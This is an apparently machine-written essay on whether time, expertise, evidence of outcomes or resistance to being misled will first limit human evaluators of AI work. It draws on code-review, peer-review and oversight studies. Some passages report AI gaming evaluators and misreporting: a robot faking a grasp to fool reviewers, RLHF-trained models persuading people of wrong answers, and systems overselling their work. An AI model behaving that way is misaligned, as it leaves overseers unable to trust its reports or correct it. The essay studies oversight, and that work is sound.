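# Which limits of human evaluators bind first as AI grows more capable

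## What it means for an evaluator's limit to bind

An evaluator is a person who judges the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Evaluators include contractors who compare chatbot answers, engineers who review code changes, and doctors who grade medical advice. AI developers rely on them to train a system, approve its work before anyone uses it, and measure what it can do. These tasks get harder as systems produce more work and more difficult work. Researchers disagree about what evaluators will run short of first. The answer affects which remedies are worth pursuing, since hiring more reviewers does little if none of them understands the question.

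### Where human judgement comes in

Human judgement enters training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The method rests on the intuition, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong. People's choices also carry biases, such as a preference for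 long answers or for answers that match their own beliefs, and these can pass into the finished model.

Approving work is the evaluator's more familiar job. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged there by May 2026. Engineers direct and review that work.

Evaluators also measure models' abilities. A program can score a model on problems with known answers, but somebody has to judge a design document or a piece of research. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that test collections such as HCAST, a set of software tasks, contain too few tasks that are hard to grade, and so may overstate what models can do on long projects. Adding more of these hard-to-grade tasks requires more capacity to judge the results.

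AI can often help with the judging, but *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that in some settings it cannot replace the expert. The proof compares environments that look identical to anyone who only runs the AI, because its answers pass automatic checks equally often in all of them. They differ in how often experts would find the answers faulty, which is within the permitted rate in some and above it in others. Running the AI more times cannot distinguish them, so an expert has to look at the answers. This is one reason oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

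### Four limits

The simplest limit is time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The engineers may know how to judge each change, but the number of changes would exceed their review capacity, the amount of output they can check properly in a given period.

Expertise is a separate limit from time, because a person with plenty of time may still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the examples of health advice and the analysis of a geopolitical crisis, which non-specialists cannot reliably evaluate, although they do well at labelling simple images. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, makes the same distinction between an agent that acts faster than a person can review and one that works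 outside the reviewer's field.

Sometimes a specialist with plenty of time still can't tell whether an output was good because they lack evidence of its outcome. Without that evidence, they also lack a route to the ground truth, meaning whether the output was actually correct or good, regardless of how anyone judged it. For a short program, an evaluator may be able to get the evidence in seconds by running it. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a case at the other extreme, in which the evaluator must decide whether an AI agent's long series of actions would harm somebody. The evaluator can't safely get the evidence by letting the agent act, because the actions might cause that harm.

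Finally, work that only looks good can mislead an evaluator. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early account of RLHF, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This misled the evaluators even though they knew what grasping is, and more time to think would not have helped. OpenAI made them harder to mislead by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Language models can also learn to mislead evaluators. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong, while training on a perfect reward had fewer such side effects.

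Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI point out flaws. The term has covered more than one of the four limits, as shown by two definitions quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as how to train AI models well with a limited amount of human oversight, which is chiefly a shortage of time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which is closer to a shortage of expertise. The experiments in the 2022 paper touched on both shortages, with one set of exam questions from many academic subjects and one set of reading questions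 under a time limit. On both sets, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How soon a shortage appears depends on the task. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a November 2024 essay. The distinction has since become common, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on it. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two. RLHF was developed for tasks toward the fuzzy end. As Lambert puts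 it in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer".

A fuzzy task can be easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising objects in photographs as fuzzy because it is difficult to specify what makes an answer right, but anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists of the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 dislodged the idea. A task counts as hard-to-check if human judgement of the result is unreliable and no program can test it.

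Crisp tasks have clear criteria, but a specialist may still need weeks to apply them. A task that looks crisp from outside also often involves fuzzy choices. Bowkis and colleagues mention automated red teaming, in which one AI searches another for harmful behaviour. A person or system still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

People can lose the ability to check a task years before or years after AI becomes better than them at doing it. Chess programs beat every human player, but Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that nobody has to understand the strategy to see who won. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program checks every step of such a proof, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement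 correctly expresses the theorem.

Evaluators can also reach their limit before AI surpasses human experts. In the same talk, Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling good economic policy from bad. If he is right, people might be unable to reliably check an AI adviser's work even while it is worse than a competent economist's. Volume can also defeat evaluators, even when each piece of work is easy to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI output may overwhelm oversight long before any of it exceeds expert understanding.

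There is some direct evidence that people can catch many of a model's errors even when the model is slightly better than they are at the task itself. Shi and colleagues put 3,957 safety-relevant questions to an AI model and to committees of three human raters. The model was right on 65.3% of them and the unassisted committees on 62.5%, yet the committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that the model got wrong. The raters were answering the questions themselves, not reviewing the model's answers, so this figure is at best a rough guide to what reviewers would catch.

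### When a limit binds

Evaluators are nearly always short of something. Whether the shortage matters depends on the catch rate, the share of serious errors in a body of work that evaluation finds. Write it as

$$C = f(t, k, o)$$

where $t$ is the time available per item, $k$ the evaluators' expertise and $o$ the evidence they have about outcomes. Misleading work lowers the whole function, so that the same time, expertise and evidence find fewer errors. Let $R$ be the catch rate that the use requires. A limit binds when $C$ is below $R$ and easing that limit would raise $C$ more than easing any other.

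Both conditions matter. If one engineer writes a throwaway script for private use, a low catch rate may be enough, and then no limit binds however rushed the review was. At the other extreme is a judgement that a new AI system is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a mistake there could do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed it, so $R$ has to be close to 1. (The catch rate ignores false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%, so the definition makes sense only for reviewers who reject work for a reason.)

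Suppose an AI system submits 100 code changes a week, and its intended use requires the reviewer to catch 60% of serious errors. The reviewer has time to check 40 changes properly, picks them at random, and finds 80% of the serious errors in them, so the overall catch rate is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. Doubling the reviewer's hours would allow 80 checks and raise the catch rate to 64%. Training that raised the reviewer's skill from 80% to 95% would raise the catch rate only to 38%. Time is the binding limit here, because even a flawless reviewer with the original hours would leave 60 changes unread and catch only 40% of serious errors.

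The result depends on how far each quantity can move. Improving either coverage or skill by a tenth of its current value would add the same 3.2 points, but coverage can grow to two and a half times its current level before the reviewer has read everything, while skill can grow by a quarter at most. The binding limit also changes with the requirement and the hours available. Suppose the use required 90% instead, and the hours had already doubled. Reading all 100 changes would then give only 80%, as would finding every error in the 80 already read, so neither would be enough alone.

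Time can also start to bind without anyone becoming less able or working less. If the same system submitted 800 changes a week, the reviewer would still read 40 of them, and the catch rate would fall to 4%.

Misleading work can also change which limit binds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. If the reviewer of the 100 changes now found only 20% of the serious errors in the changes read, again an invented figure, the catch rate would drop to 8%. Doubling the reviewer's hours would raise it to 16%, but finding 80% of them again would raise it to 32%, so the binding limit would now be resistance to being misled. The reviewer might not suspect this, because they would also expect to find fewer errors if the system had improved.

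For a scientific paper, unlike a pile of code changes, the limit that binds is expertise. A generalist who finds 20% of the serious errors in one day might find 25% in two, while a specialist might find 60% in one. (These figures are also invented.) With a company's five-year strategy, evidence of outcomes binds. A second week of reading or a more expert consultant may expose a bad assumption or an arithmetic error, but neither helps much in judging whether the plan is wise, because that depends on what customers and rivals do over the five years. Even then, the evidence comes from one company that followed one plan and may have been lucky.

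Forecasts differ on which of these situations evaluators will meet first as AI grows more capable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect time to run out first, because the cost of producing work is collapsing while the cost of checking it stays tied to human hours. Others expect expertise to run out first, because AI takes on ever harder tasks while the difficulty of what people can judge unaided stays the same. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) supports the view that evaluators will first lack outcomes to judge by, since some tasks offer no safe way to learn from results. Others think that AI will mislead evaluators before it outmatches them, and they can cite Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which reports that current systems often oversell their work and play down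 its problems. The most hopeful forecast is that AI assistance will keep evaluators ahead, because confirming a flaw that an assistant has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

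## The view that review time runs out first

A competent engineer can usually tell within an hour whether a small code change is sound. An AI system can write the next change in minutes, and a company can run more copies of the system at once to get more changes, but the engineer still needs an hour to review each one. Unread changes would keep piling up even if reviewers could understand every line the AI wrote.

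Companies can respond by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, but only up to a point. A team that spends a fifth of its working time on review can keep up with five times as much output if everybody stops writing code and reviews all day. If output grows beyond that, the team has to hire, spend less time on each change, or let the review queue get longer.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

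### The measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues build this forecast into a model of the whole economy, in which every task has two costs. The cost to automate, $c_A$, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify, $c_H$, is what it costs a person to check the result. It is much slower to fall, because people read and think at a limited pace and often have to wait to see what an action led to. The measurability gap is

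$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

where $m_A$ is the share of all tasks that are worth automating, because $c_A$ is low enough, and $m_H$ is the share whose results people can afford to verify, because $c_H$ is low enough. The name reflects the idea that AI can take over any task that somebody can reduce to a metric.

The two shares overlap, so there are four kinds of task. The zone names below come from Catalini and colleagues, and the numbers are only illustrative.

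| Zone | Worth automating? | Affordable to verify? | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 25 |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 15 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 25 |

Here $m_A$ is 0.60 and $m_H$ is 0.50, so the gap is 0.10. It would be easy to conclude that AI does 10 tasks that nobody can afford to check, but the table has 25 of them. The formula gives a smaller number because the 35 tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone cancel out, and what remains is

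$$\Delta m = 0.25 - 0.15$$

or the Runaway Risk Zone minus the Human Artisan Zone. Being able to check a carpenter's work does not help anyone check an AI's, so the subtraction hides part of the problem. If the Human Artisan Zone held 25 tasks instead of 15, the gap would be zero, and AI would still be doing 25 tasks without affordable checks.

Catalini and colleagues therefore also track the tasks that are automated but that people can't afford to verify, where they expect damage to build up. A firm that deploys AI on such tasks keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Deploying unverified work can therefore be profitable for each firm but harmful overall. The model's verifiable share, $s_v$, is the fraction of deployed AI work that people can afford to verify. In the example it is 35 out of 60, or 58%.

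Suppose AI now becomes cheap enough to take on 20 more tasks, 5 from the Human Artisan Zone and 15 from the Pure Tacit Zone, while verification costs stay the same. The gap rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The number of automated tasks that nobody can afford to check grows from 25 to 40, and the verifiable share drops to 50%.

However, the model is less specific about review time than it looks. The cost to verify is high for a task that takes weeks of reading, but also for one that only a few specialists understand or one whose results take ten years to appear. Catalini and colleagues put all of these into $c_H$, so a wide gap does not show which limit binds, and an economy could have one even with plenty of idle reviewers.

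In the model, a shortage of time could also turn into a shortage of expertise. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so if AI does those tasks, fewer people become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Meanwhile, existing experts write down what they know, and their employers use it to train the systems that replace them.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. That fits their model, but early systems were also better at short tasks than at long ones.

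### From lines of code to releases

Software allows a more direct test, because developers' tools record each stage of the work. A developer saves changes in small bundles called commits, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time, the team packages the project's code into a release for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They combined public activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal usage records, which helped to show when each developer first used an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many of the other developers were using AI privately. Adopters and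 their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. As a placebo test, the researchers ran the same comparison on non-AI coding tools.

The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases.

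To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless alone, and very large for two brands of the same nail. An estimate of 0.25 therefore means that code is a poor substitute for human effort.

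A standard formula shows what this implies. Let $X$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort at the next stage and $Y$ the output of that stage, with equal weights on the two inputs for simplicity:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1+3), or 0.25. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, then $Y$ is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. To go further, the developers need more human effort or a way of working that requires less of it.

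This supports the claim that people hold back AI's output, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers do. Most of the decline, from 17.3 times to 2.5 times, occurs between lines of code and pull requests, before a colleague would normally review anything. AI may write longer code for the same job, and developers may discard much of it. Review could account for some of the further drop from 2.5 to 1.3, but so could decisions about what to build and when to release it.

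Demirer and colleagues also found a shortfall unrelated to reviewing hours. In four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, the number of new products had broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new products in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the additional products were poor, or users had not found them yet.

### Inside the firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, which provides companies with software to track the work of engineering teams. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal checks, security checks and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. This let Chen and Stratton compare changes at companies that had adopted a tool with changes over the same months at companies that had not. The comparison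 assumes that both groups would have changed similarly without AI.

The August 2026 version of the paper covered 718 firms. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but did not significantly increase finished work, which Chen and Stratton measured by the tasks and projects teams marked as resolved. They found no sign that the tasks had become bigger. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

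Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the revision of 14 November, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. In the revised figures, pull requests rose by 35.7% after a firm adopted agents. Resolved tasks rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline significance. The time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change.

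The estimate for finished work rose between versions. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved tasks, but the November estimate is higher than that. The newer data run five months longer and cover a different number of firms. Both versions show a bottleneck in review, but they give different estimates of how much finished work gets through it.

Firms' response was broadly consistent with the forecast. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If all the labour that left coding went into review, then review's share of the combined labour rose from about a third to about half. On that rough calculation, the same staff could at most double their current reviewing, even if everyone stopped writing code.

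The extra effort seems to have worked so far. Bug reports per developer did not rise significantly (the estimate was slightly negative), even though the drafts reaching reviewers had become worse in Chen and Stratton's model. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams approve AI-written changes without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revised paper because the typical firm in the data was reviewing more carefully.

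He still cautioned that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports does not show how many failures were serious. Bug reports also include only errors that somebody has noticed. If reviewers are letting through subtle mistakes that take a year to cause trouble, the data would not show them yet.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times as high as in the first case. The simulation does not establish that review can speed up that much, but it gives an idea of how much money a firm could make by approving changes faster, whether or not anyone still reads them properly. Woodruff worries that faster careful review and faster careless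 approval would look the same on a manager's dashboard. Some firms already set targets that could add to the pressure to approve changes quickly. The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has aimed since mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

### Delays and missed errors

A slower queue shows that reviewers' time is scarce without showing that their judgement has failed. A limit binds only when the catch rate is below what the use requires. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers seem to have kept up their standards by letting the queue grow. The shortage of time limited how much software the firms finished, but there is little sign that it limited the share of errors reviewers caught.

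The delay could turn into missed errors if reviewers were no longer free to make people wait, for example because of a deadline or a competitor's launch. How close firms are to that point is hard to tell from the length of the delay. Suppose a reviewer can complete $\mu$ reviews a day and $\lambda$ changes arrive each day, both with random variation. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is

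$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

days. A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8 will take half a day on average. With 9 arrivals the average is a full day, and with 9.5 it is two days. A modest rise in volume can therefore double the delay, and a few extra reviewing hours can reverse it. Once arrivals reach 10 a day, the delay never settles, and sooner or later somebody has to leave changes unread or read them less carefully.

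Volume also can't fully explain the firms' delays, because each review took longer once it had begun. The quality of the drafts seems to be part of the cause. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while the pull requests stayed about the same size. If draft quality is part of the problem, better AI could ease the shortage of time by producing drafts that need less correction. The forecast that the shortage will get worse as AI improves would then hold only if the number of drafts grew faster than the work needed on each one shrank.

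Jellyfish's own account of the study's preliminary results, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also suggests that the queue was not there from the start. Jellyfish wrote that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster.

In two studies of public GitHub projects, by contrast, pull requests from AI agents were typically merged faster than those from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports this for the median pull request in every month of its data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports it for the average pull request from each of the five agents it covered, although those from four of the agents attracted more comments than human ones.

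The review queue could still be growing despite these results, because they compare agents' changes with people's and would not show a delay that affected both. Developers may also give agents easier tasks, and some of the speed comes from skipping review. In May 2025, 34% of the public projects that received pull requests from agents merged all of them without review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 13%. This fall is evidence against the simplest version of the forecast, in which people give up on reviewing as the volume grows. But many public projects are personal, and a missed error in them may hardly matter, so they are weak evidence of how firms would behave under pressure.

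### Whose hours are scarce

Another figure from the November revision suggests that an apparent shortage of time may really be a shortage of expertise. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company may have thousands of engineering hours available each week but only three people who understand its payment system. If a change to that system waits four days for one of them, the delay looks like a shortage of time. An available engineer from another team could review the change sooner, but might miss an error.

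Engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described this kind of shortage. According to Pipeline Mag, one worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer could look at them about once a week. Woodruff mentions a company that began to require senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. The company chose a longer review queue because it did not trust the other people who had time to read the code to judge it.

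Woodruff concludes that firms cannot solve the shortage simply by hiring, because review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. The 82.8% figure does not prove this, since teams may choose colleagues who know the code for their speed, and the figure doesn't measure what a reviewer new to the code would have missed. If that reviewer could find the same errors by spending three hours instead of one, the firm could make up for missing expertise with more time, but if they would still miss the errors after a week, expertise is the binding limit, however long the queue is.

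The number of people who know the code could also shrink. Engineers learn a system largely by writing parts of it, and Chen and Stratton's estimates imply that they now spend less time writing code. Reviewing may teach them enough to make up for this, but only 26% of respondents in the survey Kerner describes were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. If familiarity declines, the Missing Junior Loop would operate inside individual firms, and a lack of expertise would gradually replace a lack of hours as the main cause of the same queue.

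### What would count against the forecast

Under this forecast, time binds first wherever AI produces many items that a competent person could check one by one. This is most likely to start with code. Expertise would become the limit later, as fewer people learn to do the work themselves, or as AI moves on to tasks that its reviewers do not understand. The same pattern could appear in science and mathematics if AI produced far more papers and proofs than specialists could read. It is less plausible for strategic advice, where a board may have only one plan to consider and several weeks to discuss it.

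A planted-error test, in which researchers insert known errors into work and count how many the reviewers find, could check the prediction directly. One group of reviewers could have their usual time, a second could have twice as much, and a third could have the usual time but know the code well. If the second group found many more errors than the others, that would support the prediction. If doubling the time barely helped and knowing the code helped a lot, expertise would be the binding limit. Code changes would have to arrive at a realistic rate, because a reviewer with only one change to read is not short of time.

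Ordinary company records could also count against this view. If output kept growing over the next few years, approval times fell back to their old level, and serious failures stayed rare without firms adding reviewers, the shortage of time would look like a temporary result of poor drafts. But if approval times fell and serious failures became more common some months later, it would be more likely that firms had stopped waiting for proper reviews.

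## The view that expertise runs out first

Extra time helps reviewers catch only the errors they are able to recognise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of lay workers judging string theory, a mathematical attempt to unify the forces of nature. Even after a year with one paper, they could not tell whether its main equation was right. People who expect expertise to run out first think AI will put specialists in the same position, starting in science and mathematics.

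A simple model separates this from a shortage of time. Let $h$ be the share of serious errors that an evaluator would recognise given unlimited time. Let $p$ be the share of the recognisable errors still unfound that the evaluator finds in each day of work. After $n$ days, the catch rate is

$$C = h\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

Suppose one evaluator can recognise 90% of the errors and each day finds a fifth of those they can recognise but have yet to find. Another can recognise only 30% but finds 60% of the remaining recognisable errors each day. After one day, both have caught 18% of all the errors. After five days, the first has caught about 60%, while the second has nearly reached their limit of 30%. A one-day test would therefore not show that the first needs more time and the second needs more expertise.

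On this view, $h$ will fall as AI takes on harder work, until it is below the catch rate that the use requires.

### Too complex to understand, too subtle to catch

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that when an AI system is less capable than its evaluators, they can read a transcript of what it did and tell whether anything was wrong. The developer can then change the training and read new transcripts to see whether the problem is gone. A system smarter than its evaluators might do things "too complex for you to understand", with problems "too subtle for you to catch". The developer would then not know what to correct, or whether a correction had worked.

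Hubinger did not think evaluators had run out of expertise yet. People could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, and when they needed AI help with a long one, it was because of its length. So even on his account, people reviewing AI agents' behaviour run short of time first. He expects them to run short of expertise later, and worries about that more because careful reading will no longer solve the problem.

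Research may reach that point sooner. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic, a collection of papers and some computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, proofs and paper-length drafts in optimisation theory and several physical sciences. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but wrote that they lacked the time, "and for some results perhaps the ability", to decide which of the rest to trust.

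One flaw in that output is an example of a subtle problem. The agents had built a program to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems, and reported that it had certified bounds for 269 of 289 test cases. Other agents later audited the program and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected, some for discrepancies of at most about two ten-billionths. After repairs, the program certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, and no person had looked at the work before the agents corrected it, so nobody knows whether a human reviewer would have noticed the flaw.

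### Non-experts as stand-ins

Researchers cannot easily test specialists against an AI that outmatches them while no such AI exists. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching, and Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end. The non-experts stand in for future specialists, who will not have the ground truth that the experts provide in these experiments.

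Anthropic used existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants had too little knowledge for the exam questions and too little time for the reading questions, which allowed five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the group scores combine four people's answers, weighted by confidence.

| | Short of knowledge | Short of time |
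|---|---|---|
| One person unaided (average) | 57 | 49 |
| Group unaided | 66 | 50 |
| Model alone (best method) | 66 | 67 |
| Group with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90 | 94 |

The model made up for missing time better than for missing knowledge. With its help, the hurried group closed about five-sixths of the gap between its unaided score and the score of unhurried readers. The group that lacked knowledge closed half of its gap to the experts.

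The participants' notes suggest why. People short of time could ask the model for a quotation and then find it in the story, but people who did not know the subject had little to check the model's answers against. Anthropic saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible. Even at the highest possible confidence, 99%, the group's combined answers to exam questions were right only 81% of the time.

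This evidence is suggestive at best. Each group had four people and answered 100 questions with the model's help, the two tasks differ in other ways, and the expert score on the exams is an estimate. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a more capable AI could count on. The model is long out of date, though researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who want software but can't judge the code. The full version of the design requires an expert who is better than the model, so it will become harder to run in the fields where this forecast matters most.

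### How many errors specialists find

Specialists already judge each other's work in peer review, and researchers have tested them by planting errors in papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira survey three such trials, all from medicine, in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors.

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers at a general medical journal a paper with eight weaknesses inserted. The 221 who replied found two on average, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues gave 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

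In the largest trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, another general medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, one before the training and two after it, and each paper contained nine major errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors, so the catch rate rose only from 29% to 33%, and little of that rise came from training.

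Reviewers who find a fatal flaw may see no point in listing the others, so the catch rates may understate how many errors they notice. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Among those who did not reject them, fewer than 40% spotted that patients had not been properly randomized to treatments, a basic flaw in a clinical trial.

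The trials are good evidence that expert review misses most serious errors in medical papers, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers lacked expertise. A medical researcher who missed a biased randomisation would probably recognise it once somebody pointed it out, which suggests a high $h$ and a low $p$. The reviewers also worked quickly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), a review of such experiments, reports average times of just under two hours per manuscript in a trial of training at the *BMJ*. None of the three trials tested whether reviewers would find more errors if they had more time.

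The weak effect of training doesn't settle whether expertise runs out first either. The 2016 review found no effect on the quality of reports, and Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded from a later set of ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. A short course can remind a doctor to check how patients were allocated, but it can't give the doctor a statistician's expertise. To test the effect of expertise properly, researchers would have to give the same paper to people with very different levels of it.

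All three trials also took place before AI systems could write papers. AI-written papers could be harder to check than the papers in these trials if their mistakes are less familiar to reviewers, or easier if the AI avoids elementary errors of method. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, describes code that runs without trouble but implements the wrong algorithm. A reviewer who read only the finished paper could miss that mistake even if they spent two weeks on it instead of two hours.

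Judging whether a paper is good is harder still, because specialists disagree. Across 48 studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, one common measure of agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More expertise helps evaluators catch more errors only where experts know what counts as an error.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics should be a hard test of this forecast, because a proof is either valid or not and all the evidence is on the page. If specialists run out of expertise even there, the cause can't be vague criteria or missing outcomes.

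In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%. It wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics in the process, or more than 20 million words, and the staff member had no way to judge the proof.

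The proof was far beyond the expertise of the person who requested it, but specialists could check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and the proof then went through formal verification. A second proof by a different method later gave the same bounds. This is evidence against the forecast, or at least against the idea that mathematics had reached the limit by then.

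OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has been harder to absorb. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time, and a computer check took another 17 hours. Later in September, mathematicians had still not finished reviewing the 166-page report. In the first two follow-up papers, other researchers took the construction as given and studied what it depended on. But a few weeks is not long to review a proof of that size, so mathematicians may just have needed more time.

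On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about this gap between proof and understanding. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), summarises the declaration as saying that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of understanding. A new idea normally passes through talks, private discussion and repeated simplification before students can learn it, which can take decades. The medallists complain that companies have announced some AI solutions too hastily for anyone to work out what is new or to credit earlier work.

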